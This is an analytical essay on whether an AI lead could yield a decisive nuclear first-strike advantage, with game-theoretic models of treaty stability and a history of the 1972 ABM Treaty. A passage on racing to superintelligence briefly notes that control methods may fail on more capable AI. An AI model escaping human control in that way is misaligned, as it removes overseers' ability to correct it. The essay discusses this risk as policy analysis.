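pimpale's essay assumes less capable AI, with systems in the mid-2030s that can do most programming and office work but are not necessarily superintelligent. pimpale says that the tools for a disarming strike mostly rely on known technology, and that cost is what stops countries from building them. If AI did most of the design work and made production far cheaper, a superpower could afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. It could then strike without warning in peacetime, when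 mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once a country has a sufficient lead in AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes a similar case, in which military hardware becomes about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

Patell and Guest report that Coates, in forthcoming work, concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to produce a decisive strategic advantage, because too many technical conditions would have to hold. Winter-Levy and Lalwani give similar reasons.

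Cost is one point in dispute. A government that spent $100 billion a year for five years on 100,000 orbiting interceptors would have $5 million to build and launch each one. That isn't absurd if AI cuts costs as much as pimpale expects. But even with a tenfold cut, the $3.5 trillion shield would still cost $350 billion, and it was only meant to stop an attack from North Korea.

They also disagree about who adapts faster. pimpale thinks that the side with better AI can answer each countermeasure before the weaker side comes up with another. Winter-Levy thinks that many countermeasures are cheap and simple enough for a technologically backward state, and that the attacker has to defeat all of them at once. Each could be right about different weapons, since a dummy truck takes very little time to build and a new class of quieter submarine takes many years.

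The sceptics' other main point is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. An attacker can't practise on the rival's real submarines or command networks without risking the war it is preparing for. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe it and then risk the country on it. pimpale discusses whether leaders would tolerate the deaths and the risk of retaliation, but mainly asks whether the strike is technically possible.

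The weakest part of pimpale's case is probably its need for surprise. The plan works best against a rival that is off guard, and 100,000 interceptors passing overhead would give that rival good reason to send its submarines to sea. pimpale acknowledges this and suggests that an attacker might disguise some space weapons as commercial satellites. Other preparations would be easier to hide. Winter-Levy points out that a country using AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collects might give no outward sign of it. But pimpale says the plan depends on missile defence, which is hard to hide on a large scale.

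### Decisive or overwhelming

How much of a rival's arsenal a strike must destroy also depends on how much damage the attacker is willing to take. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be of little use, because the other 10% could still devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so being able to destroy some of a rival's weapons is worthwhile even if others survive. Winter-Levy treats this as a political question that technology can't settle.

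In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes two kinds of advantage that people in this dispute often conflate. A state with a *decisive* strategic advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its aims against any rival. A state with an *overwhelming* strategic advantage could also achieve them with negligible losses. In the example above, a state that let 4 warheads through and then won the war would have a decisive but not an overwhelming advantage. Patell and Guest's stricter standard rules out disastrous retaliation, so by that standard the advantage might not be decisive.

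A treaty is affected by whether an advantage is overwhelming or only decisive. If it is only decisive, its holder still has something to lose by using it, and the weaker side still has something to bargain with. An overwhelming advantage would remove both the holder's risk and the weaker side's bargaining power.

A state might also try to get around nuclear weapons by using superintelligence to dominate its rivals economically or through cyberattacks and propaganda. Such pressure has a poor record against nuclear states. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but they have had little success making it do anything it strongly opposes.

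### How a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months would do little for a country that needs several years to build its weapons, but Delaney explains how a small lead could grow. Once AI can do most AI research, the side with better AI improves it faster, and then has even better AI for the next round.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and automation doubles its pace of progress. If the follower continues at the old pace, then after a year the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the follower one. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the gap has grown from three to fifteen. If the follower instead automates three months after the leader and also doubles its pace, the gap grows only to six. The follower is still three calendar months behind, but each month now contains twice as much progress. The difference in what the two sides can do can therefore grow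 even when the lag in months stays the same.

How far has this gone? In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's own researchers use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Tasks that would take a person | Finished by agents without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
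| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

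These figures measure how much work agents finish, not how much faster AI improves as a result. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, addressed that question at another company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

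These findings alarm the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself in a continuing cycle, less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue the opposite. Forecasters often use benchmarks to extrapolate the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time. For September 2026 that method gave nearly 27 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which would then be about 12 minutes.

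Naam's 12-minute figure is compatible with METR's doubling. A company can speed up a lot with assistants that often fail, if it runs many of them and people catch the mistakes. But a system that is reliable for only 12 minutes at a time still needs those people, so it is some way from the self-sustaining cycle that would turn a lead of months into a lead of years.

Weapons would also take longer to develop than software. pimpale notes that however good AI becomes, research eventually has to wait for experiments. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, six for design and four for testing and construction. If AI makes design ten times faster, the programme still takes 4.6 years, and even instant design would only bring it down to four. To cut the total to two years, AI would have to speed up testing and construction as well.

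### The gap between American and Chinese models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

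The 93-day figure depends partly on when the gap was measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. pimpale estimated the American lead over China at seven months.

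So on public evidence, China is roughly three to seven months behind. That evidence leaves out models that companies haven't released, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. A government worried about a secret project would care most about those models. The scores also don't reflect how many copies of a model each country can run. China has less compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), and Delaney thinks this might keep it from competing even if it had the same models.

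Still, three to seven months is short compared with the two to five years that pimpale thinks an attacker would need. To carry out a disarming strike, the leading side would have to widen its current lead a great deal, and its rival would have to fail to respond for years. A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear rival therefore looks out of reach for now. That conclusion is less certain over the life of a treaty meant to last through the 2030s, especially if METR is right about the pace of AI progress. pimpale's mid-2030s scenario assumes that AI keeps improving at about the speed of the past few years.

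### When the advantage is feared but not real

The governments' own beliefs are a separate question. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Chinese intelligence agencies will probably know what American laboratories are building, but it is much harder to know what that will lead to. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore fail to foresee a real American advantage, or be terrified of one that does not exist.

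Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would see a one-in-eight chance that all three are true. Whether that is enough to make it break a treaty, sabotage the American project or go to war depends on what it expects from the alternatives.

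The leading state can be wrong as well. Horowitz describes "hype periods", early in the life of a technology, when people think it works better than it does and stop looking for its mistakes. A government might then believe too readily that its system had found every submarine. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the technology is better than its users think, and a state could have an advantage without knowing it.

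Fear of a first strike can do harm even if nobody attacks. Horowitz argues that nuclear states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are less confident that they can retaliate. Winter-Levy gives examples that don't involve AI. A worried state might let lower-ranking officers launch its weapons, in case an attack cuts off their superiors, or make its missile trucks drive faster so that they are harder to hit. Both measures make it more likely that some weapons will survive a first strike, but they also raise the risk of a nuclear accident.

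## Calculating whether each side gains by keeping the deal

Even if nobody can win outright today, a government has to work out whether it does better over the years by keeping a limit or by breaking it. That depends on how much it would gain by cheating, how soon the other side would notice, and how much it cares about what happens afterwards. Game theory can combine these factors with simple arithmetic. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a treaty on advanced AI would be worth to Washington or Beijing. The models are mainly useful for showing what would make a stable deal break down.

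### Keeping a limit year after year

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. But treaties last for years, and a state that cheats this year may lose the other side's cooperation for good.

Suppose that in each period a state gets R = 3 if both sides keep the limit, T = 5 if it cheats alone, and P = 1 if both cheat. Let δ be the weight the state gives to the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next period counts as 9 now.

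Each side keeps the limit until it sees the other break it, and after that it never cooperates again. A payment received every period for ever is worth that payment divided by 1 − δ, so keeping the limit is worth R/(1 − δ). A cheater gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that values next year's payoffs at least half as much as this year's will keep the deal.

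That assumes the other side notices after one period. If it takes *k* periods to notice, the cheater collects T in each of them, and δ^*k* must be at least 0.5. With *k* = 4, δ must be at least 0.84. A government with a δ of 0.9 a year would keep this deal even if it could hide its cheating for six and a half years. Fairly slow inspection can be enough when cheating brings only a few years of higher payoffs.

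The offence-defence balance affects T, since a cheater gains less when defence takes few resources. If T is 3.5 instead of 5, the δ needed in the four-period case falls from 0.84 to 0.67. If attack takes few resources and T is 9, the δ needed is 0.93.

The patience that would keep a deal going can also delay its signing, because a government that expects a treaty to last a long time has more reason to hold out for better terms.

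### When cheating might win outright

Now add a decisive prize. The cheater works in secret for *k* periods and then makes its bid. With probability *q* it succeeds and gets V in every period for ever. Otherwise both sides go back to cheating and get P. Keeping the limit is now the better choice only if

δ^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − *q*(V − P))

Let V = 10. If *q* is 10% and the cheating stays hidden for four periods, the right-hand side is 2/3.1, or about 0.65, so δ has to be about 0.90. The last column below shows how long cheating could stay hidden before it became worthwhile for a government with a δ of 0.9 a year.

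| Chance that cheating wins outright | δ needed if it stays hidden for 4 periods | Longest safe delay at δ = 0.9 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.84 | 6.6 years |
| 5% | 0.87 | 5.4 years |
| 10% | 0.90 | 4.2 years |
| 20% | 0.98 | 11 months |
| More than 22% | No δ is high enough | None |

The 22% limit is (R − P)/(V − P), or 2/9. An extremely patient state gives little weight to the few years of hidden cheating, so it compares 3 a year for ever with a gamble between 10 a year and 1 a year. The gamble is better when the chance of getting 10 is above 22%. Above that limit, more patience doesn't make the deal worth keeping, because a patient government also puts a high value on a permanent prize.

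The temptation to cheat depends heavily on how much winning is worth. A very patient state would need a 50% chance of success to be tempted if winning were worth 5 a year, but only a 2% chance if it were worth 100. These percentages assume that a cheater who fails loses only the treaty. If failure led to a war worth −5 a year, the chance needed when V = 10 would rise from 22% to 53%.

In the ordinary repeated game, faster detection shortens the time a cheater benefits from breaking the deal. When there is a decisive prize, detection has to give the victim time to respond, so that *q*, the cheater's chance of winning, stays low. Suppose each hidden year adds three percentage points to *q*, so that it reaches 21% after seven years and 24% after eight. Inspectors who needed eight years to find a secret project would then be too slow to sustain the deal, however patient both governments were.

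*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes the extreme case, in which two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. (Fearon cites Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) for a formal model of this.) States with secure second-strike forces are not in this position, because they can still retaliate after a surprise attack.

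Fearon also works out how large an advantage from striking first must be to rule out any stable peace. Suppose each of two rivals would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 30% of the time if the other did, and that war would inflict losses on each equal to 15% of the value of what they are disputing. Each can expect 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 from attacking first, so each needs at least 55% to stay peaceful, which is impossible because the two shares would total 110%. If the losses are 25% instead, each needs only 45%, so a peaceful split is possible. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often caused a war by itself. Leaders in 1914 thought it was huge, yet the same powers had been living in peace with the same weapons. The advantage seems more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

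### A known last day

The threat to stop cooperating deters cheating only if there are later periods in which to carry it out. Suppose both sides know that their dealings will end after ten periods. Both cheat in the tenth, because neither can be punished afterwards. In the ninth, both know that they will cheat in the tenth whatever happens, so they gain nothing by behaving well and cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. Cooperation never starts, although both sides would have been better off with ten periods of it, or even five.

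The arrival of a decisive strategic advantage could be a last day in this sense. If both governments were sure that one of them would dominate the other from 2035, neither could deter cheating by threatening to punish it after that date. A treaty's expiry date usually isn't a last day, because the two governments can still reward and punish each other after it.

Governments are unlikely to know such a date, and their uncertainty makes the deal easier to sustain. Suppose a government's patience alone gives it a δ of 0.95, and each year there is a 90% chance that the relationship continues. If cheating doesn't affect what happens after the relationship ends, the government's effective δ is the product of the two, 0.855. That is just enough to sustain the ordinary deal with four years of hidden cheating, which needs 0.84, but less than the 0.90 needed when cheating also has a 10% chance of winning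 outright.

Uncertainty helps less if the danger is visibly growing. With a 2% chance each year that the relationship ends, the same government has an effective δ of 0.93, and the ordinary deal holds. Once the chance reaches 20%, δ is 0.76 and the deal fails. If both sides can foresee when that will happen, and don't expect the danger to fall again, they can treat that moment as the known last day and reason backward from it. Two governments that disagree about when AI will become decisive, or admit they have no idea, may therefore find it easier to cooperate than two that share a confident forecast.

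### Why a declining state may attack

A deal can also collapse when nobody has cheated, because a side that is falling behind may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon thought that this usual explanation of preventive war was incomplete, because it doesn't show why the two sides can't settle instead. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer. The rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it ought to be willing to make concessions to the declining one.

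The reason is that the buying off would have to continue after the balance has changed. Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 in each period. War would decide who gets the whole pie for ever, at a cost of *c* per period to each side. The declining state's odds of winning are p1 now and p2 from the next period onwards. Once the rising state is stronger, it will leave the declining state only as much as it could get by fighting, which is p2 − *c* per period. The most the rising state can offer in the meantime is the whole pie in the first period. The declining state therefore chooses between

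- fighting now, worth (p1 − *c*)/(1 − δ), and
- waiting, worth at most 1 + δ(p2 − *c*)/(1 − δ).

A side fights if p1 − δp2 is greater than (1 − δ)(1 + *c*). This is Fearon's condition, except that Fearon counts the cost of war once instead of in every period.

With δ = 0.9, *c* = 0.1 and p1 = 0.5, the declining state fights if its odds of winning are about to drop below roughly 43%. If they will drop to 40%, fighting now is worth 4.0 to it and waiting is worth 3.7. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, and the rising state might sincerely promise one. But from the next period the rising state could insist on 70% of the pie, and the declining state would have to accept.

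As Fearon puts it, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. So two governments can understand each other's intentions perfectly and still go to war.

Patience makes this problem worse. At δ = 0.5, the declining state in the example never fights, whatever happens to its odds. At δ = 0.99, a drop from 50% to 49% is enough to make it fight. Caring more about the distant future makes a government more likely to keep a deal in the repeated game, but also more likely to attack when it expects to decline.

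The 43% figure also assumes, as Fearon's model does, that the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) derives a more general condition, based on the most that the rising state could credibly leave to the declining state. With the same numbers, war is certain under this condition only if the declining state's odds are soon to fall below about 23%. Between 23% and 43%, peace depends on how the two states divide what they save.

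Under Powell's condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. In the example, a fall from 50% to 20% meets the condition if it happens in a single year, but not if it is spread evenly over ten years. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works in much the same way, because a state that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

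Some concessions give the side that receives them more power to demand others. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the improved position to demand more, and both sides seem to have wanted to avoid the war that followed. An arms-control treaty can create the same problem if it requires one side to give up something that would help it resist the next demand.

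Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, Germany feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down in July, so the fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it alone. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that economic shifts large and fast enough to start a preventive war are exceedingly rare.

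Writers disagree about whether AI would produce one of those rare shifts and how rivals would respond. Patell and Guest note that views differ dramatically, with Hendrycks and colleagues thinking preventive conflict likely and Burdette and colleagues thinking it unlikely. Nuclear weapons are a large part of the case that it is unlikely, because they make war so destructive. If war in the example did more than 0.4 of damage to each side per period, the declining state would not fight even to avoid losing everything from the next period on. Preventive attack becomes a danger again if leaders believe they can attack with little damage to themselves, for example by disabling data centres without starting a wider war.

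### How far both sides can disarm

The models so far treat the limit as given. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, looks at how much two states will arm and how far they can agree to cut back. In each period, both choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter an attack or take territory, and give it more influence over other disputes even if it never uses them. Both states would save money by competing less, but if they cut back too far, a state would gain more by attacking than by living with the existing arrangement. Fearon calls this restriction on cuts the "war constraint".

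Arms spending tightens this constraint. For example, a state has an income of 100, and conquering its rival would be worth 150, while losing would leave it with nothing. If it spends 10 on arms, it has 90 left in peacetime and will attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If it spends 40, it has 60 left and will attack at any chance above 40%. The rival then needs stronger forces to deter it, and paying for them reduces the rival's own peacetime income, so the rival also has less to lose from war.

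This differs from the usual security dilemma, in which peaceful states arm because they cannot be sure that others are peaceful. In Fearon's model, states can be stuck with high spending even if neither has any doubts about the other, so better information about intentions would not free them from it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which extends this model, finds that reducing the attacker's advantage, and so the reward for attacking, does help within a certain range.

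The war constraint means that deeper cuts are not always safer. Hiding fifty missiles changes little if each side has a thousand, but it might allow a state to win if each has ten. An earlier arms-race model by Fearon also suggests that when one of two equal states departs from the expected pattern of building, the risk of war is greater the earlier in the race it does so.

### Is a race to superintelligence a stag hunt?

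If Katzke and Futerman are right, much of the arithmetic about the temptation to break the deal is unnecessary for superintelligence. In their stag hunt, a state gets 10 from mutual restraint and only 2 from racing alone. With those numbers, the first formula above gives a negative required δ, so even a government with no patience would keep the deal, provided it trusted the other to do the same. On this view, inspection is mostly needed to establish that trust, and there is little need for enforcement.

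Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They then ask what would happen to a country that tried to build it first.

A country could win a race to superintelligence only if its rival let it finish. If the rival could steal the research, the country would lose its lead. Otherwise, the rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The leading country might avoid an attack if its rival had not noticed how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race. It might also keep the project secret, though Katzke and Futerman think this is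 unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or the race might be so close that the rival still expected to win, but that would leave no time for safety.

The winner would then have to control the AI it had built. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement. But control methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on much more capable ones, and fast improvement leaves little time to invent new methods. A system strong enough to defeat any foreign army would also make a coup at home much easier.

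For this to be a stag hunt, each state must prefer mutual restraint to racing alone (R above T). Each must also prefer racing alongside the other to being left behind (P above S, where S is what a state gets if it holds back and its rival doesn't). The argument depends mostly on the first condition, which is quite sensitive to how confident a government is that it can win safely. Suppose winning safely is worth 15, failure is worth 0, and mutual restraint is worth 10 as before. If a government gives itself an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, its chance of getting past them all is 51%. Racing alone is then worth 7.7, which is less than restraint. At 90% for each danger, the overall chance is 73%, racing alone is worth 10.9, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If failure is worth −100, the government needs to be nearly 99% sure about each danger before it would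 race alone. Katzke and Futerman's case is therefore strong if leaders regard failure as the end of their country, but weak if they see it as a costly setback.

The deal fails if even one government is confident that it can win the race safely. If that government values racing alone at 15, it will race whatever the other does. The other may sincerely prefer that both hold back, as in a stag hunt, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it will race too. The confident government would hold back only if it expected a penalty for racing or became less sure that it could win safely.

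There is also a problem with how much trust the deal needs. Katzke and Futerman say that less is needed as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing gets wider, because the parties have more to gain from cooperating. The exact minimum is

(P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T))

In this expression, the required trust rises with P − S, or how much worse it is to be left behind than to race. That is why it rose so steeply in the earlier example, where only the harm from being cheated changed. The gap Katzke and Futerman refer to, R − P, isn't in the expression. They assume a decisive military advantage throughout, which would make S very low. Their assumptions therefore make both racing and trusting a rival look dangerous, and "far from perfect" verification may not be enough.

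A further weakness is that a coup would endanger the country, but the people who would be in charge might see it as an opportunity. Powell makes a related point about war: a faction in power may choose to fight if winning helps it stay there, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total. A leader who expects to control half of 10 under mutual restraint and 90% of 8 after a successful race will race, because 7.2 is more than 5, even though the country is worse off. Katzke and Futerman leave out this possibility because they treat each state as a single actor concerned with its own survival.

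Fearon is sceptical about stag hunts for a different reason. He finds it far-fetched that two governments that both prefer mutual restraint, and have no other problem, couldn't simply talk and agree. That is encouraging if the race really is a stag hunt, but a promise of restraint is weak evidence that a state will hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's table, a state that intends to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if it doesn't, so it also has a reason to promise restraint.

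A government also cannot always prove what it knows about its own strength. Before their war with Japan in 1904, Russian leaders badly underestimated the Japanese army. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct them just by saying how good its forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. A government with an unexpectedly capable AI system would be in a similar position. Its rival would have to estimate the government's chance of a decisive win from outside, and might put it at 5% when the government put it at 25%.

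## Choosing what to limit: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Negotiators can make a secret bid for victory less likely to succeed by limiting something that takes years to build and is hard to hide. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave almost all of their people undefended against each other's missiles, because a working missile defence would let either country attack without fearing retaliation.

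### Why limit a defence?

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, tried to explain the idea to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

Even a small missile defence can block retaliation if its owner strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side builds a defence that can stop 100. If the other side attacks with all its warheads, 900 get through. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the other side has only 100 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all. If both sides have such defences, each can escape retaliation only by striking first.

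McNamara also thought that a shield would not stay effective for long. According to Time's *The ABM*, he presented estimates in 1967 that a $12.2 billion system might cut American deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to 40 million, and a $21.7 billion system to 30 million. These estimates assumed that the Soviet Union would not respond, but McNamara was certain it would. The State Department's Office of the Historian records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with McNamara's conclusion because they thought saving some lives and protecting some of the retaliatory force would justify the cost.

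McNamara had good evidence for expecting a response, because the United States was already responding to the missile defence that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he reported that the United States had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on ways to get its missiles through. It was also developing MIRVs, the missiles with several separately aimed warheads. According to a declassified summary published by the National Security Archive, the new warheads would get through Soviet defences more easily, and their greater accuracy would make them better at destroying Soviet forces. The Soviet defence therefore gave the United States a reason to build weapons that were also more useful for a first strike.

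### The price of stopping one more warhead

For missile defence, Jervis's dollar-for-dollar test is called the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what a defender pays to stop one more warhead with what the attacker pays to add it.

Here is an example with invented prices. An interceptor costs $10 million and hits its target 55% of the time, the figure used earlier for current American interceptors. Four interceptors will all miss the same target about 4% of the time, so a defender needs four per warhead to be roughly 96% sure of stopping it. The attacker pays $20 million for a missile with one warhead, $5 million for each extra warhead, and $1 million for a set of seven decoys that the defender's sensors can't tell apart from warheads.

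| What the attacker adds | Attacker's cost | Interceptors needed | Defender's cost | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile with one warhead | $20 million | 4 | $40 million | $2 |
| Missile with three warheads | $30 million | 12 | $120 million | $4 |
| Missile with three warheads and seven decoys | $31 million | 40 | $400 million | $13 |

MIRVs help the attacker because each missile, the expensive part, delivers three warheads. The advantage is greater if the attacker already owns the missile, because adding two warheads costs it $10 million, while the eight extra interceptors cost the defender $80 million. Decoys help the attacker even more, as long as the defender can't recognise them.

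To break even against the missile in the last row, the defender would need interceptors that cost less than $800,000 each. If better sensors let the defender pick out every decoy, its cost would fall back to $4 for each dollar the attacker spends. The defender could also shoot the missile down in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before it has released anything. Four interceptors could then stop all three warheads and the decoys for $40 million, or about $1.30 per attacker's dollar. Planners of ambitious shields keep returning to boost-phase defence for this reason, even though it is very hard to have an interceptor close enough in time.

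Paul Nitze, one of President Reagan's arms control advisers, turned this comparison into a rule in a speech in February 1985. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (2010), the United States would deploy a missile defence only if it was feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that an extra unit of defence must cost less than the extra unit of offence needed to defeat it. Survivability matters because a defence that is easy to destroy gives the enemy a reason to strike first.

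Reagan adopted the last two conditions that May in a secret directive, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). The directive explains that the cost rule matters beyond saving money because a shield that fails it encourages the rival to build more missiles.

The rule works best between rivals with similar budgets. At $13 to $1, the United States could outspend North Korea, but it could not outspend Russia or China for long.

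### What the treaty allowed and banned

The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, together with an interim limit on offensive missiles. According to the official commentary in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each country "leaves unchallenged" the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through.

Most of the rules make sense as ways to slow a breakout, in which one side abandons or violates the limit fast enough to gain an advantage before the other can respond.

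| Rule | How it slowed a breakout |
| --- | --- |
| No nationwide defence, and no "base" for one | Preparing to build a shield was already a violation, so the other side could act before the shield existed. |
| Two sites at least 1,300 km apart, one for the capital and one for a missile field, each with at most 100 interceptors and 100 launchers. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. | After 1974 a cheater would start with 100 interceptors in one place. At four per warhead, they could stop 25 warheads. |
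| New early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outwards, and limits on the radars at each site | A nationwide shield needs large radars inland to guide interceptors, and these take years to build in plain view. |
| No launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and no interceptors with several independently guided warheads | A cheater could not quickly multiply the power of its permitted launchers. |
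| No giving other missiles or radars the ability to stop ballistic missiles, and no testing them for that purpose | A country could not quickly turn its air defences into a missile shield. |
| No development, testing or deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers | A cheater would have to begin with untested weapons, and its tests might give it away. |
| No transfers to other states and no deployment abroad | Neither side could have the missing parts ready on an ally's territory. |

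The rule about air defences dealt with uncertainty over what they were built to shoot down. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building a large system near Leningrad and across its European territory. McNamara could not tell Johnson whether it was meant to shoot down missiles, bombers or both. A ban on missile defences alone would have left thousands of weapons whose purpose was unclear outside the treaty.

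The radar limits show why restricting only part of a system can be enough. Suppose a nationwide shield needs 2,000 interceptors, which a country can make at 500 a year, and a network of large radars, which takes six years to build. A country that starts both today needs six years, even if it has secretly made all the interceptors beforehand, because it has to wait for the radars. But if it already has the radars, it needs only four years, and a secret stock of interceptors could cut that to a few months. Inspectors therefore get more warning by watching the slowest part, which may also be the easiest to see.

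The treaty allowed each side to modernise its permitted missile defence system and keep up to 15 launchers at test ranges. It had no expiry date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. This short notice period was much less dangerous because a side that had kept to the other rules would still have needed years to build a nationwide shield.

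### Why both governments signed

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that some American officials wanted stability, others wanted a lasting American advantage, and Congress pushed them towards the same treaty. The textbook explanation, that the United States and the Soviet Union had both come to believe that being vulnerable to each other kept them at peace, is therefore only partly true of the American government.

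President Nixon had promised voters strategic superiority. In March 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. Laird and the deputy secretary, David Packard, expected American electronics and computing to produce a far better defence than anything the Soviet Union could build. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought any such defence would upset the balance and wanted a ban as soon as possible.

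In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their twelve sites soon. If the United States couldn't build a large shield, they didn't want the Soviet Union to build one either, so they began to support a strict limit. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted low limits in principle.

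Laird and Packard soon regretted this. When it seemed Congress might pay for more sites to protect missile silos, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. It later proposed thousands of small interceptors next to American silos, with Soviet defences still confined to Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal terms.

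Although the treaty set equal limits, US officials who hoped to build a missile shield in the future still pursued an advantage by helping to keep the test ranges, the freedom to do research and the right to withdraw. Supporters of a total ban had pointed out that it would be easier to verify, because any test would be a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep learning how to build a defence. Maurer argues that the treaty gave supporters of arms control immediate limits while leaving those who wanted a shield the chance to withdraw later.

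The Soviet Union's reasons for signing are harder to establish, and Maurer warns that the evidence on them is limited and mixed. If Soviet leaders had simply shared McNamara's views, they would probably not have rebuffed Johnson's first proposal for talks. They also kept improving the missile defence around Moscow, which by 1985 was the only working one in the world.

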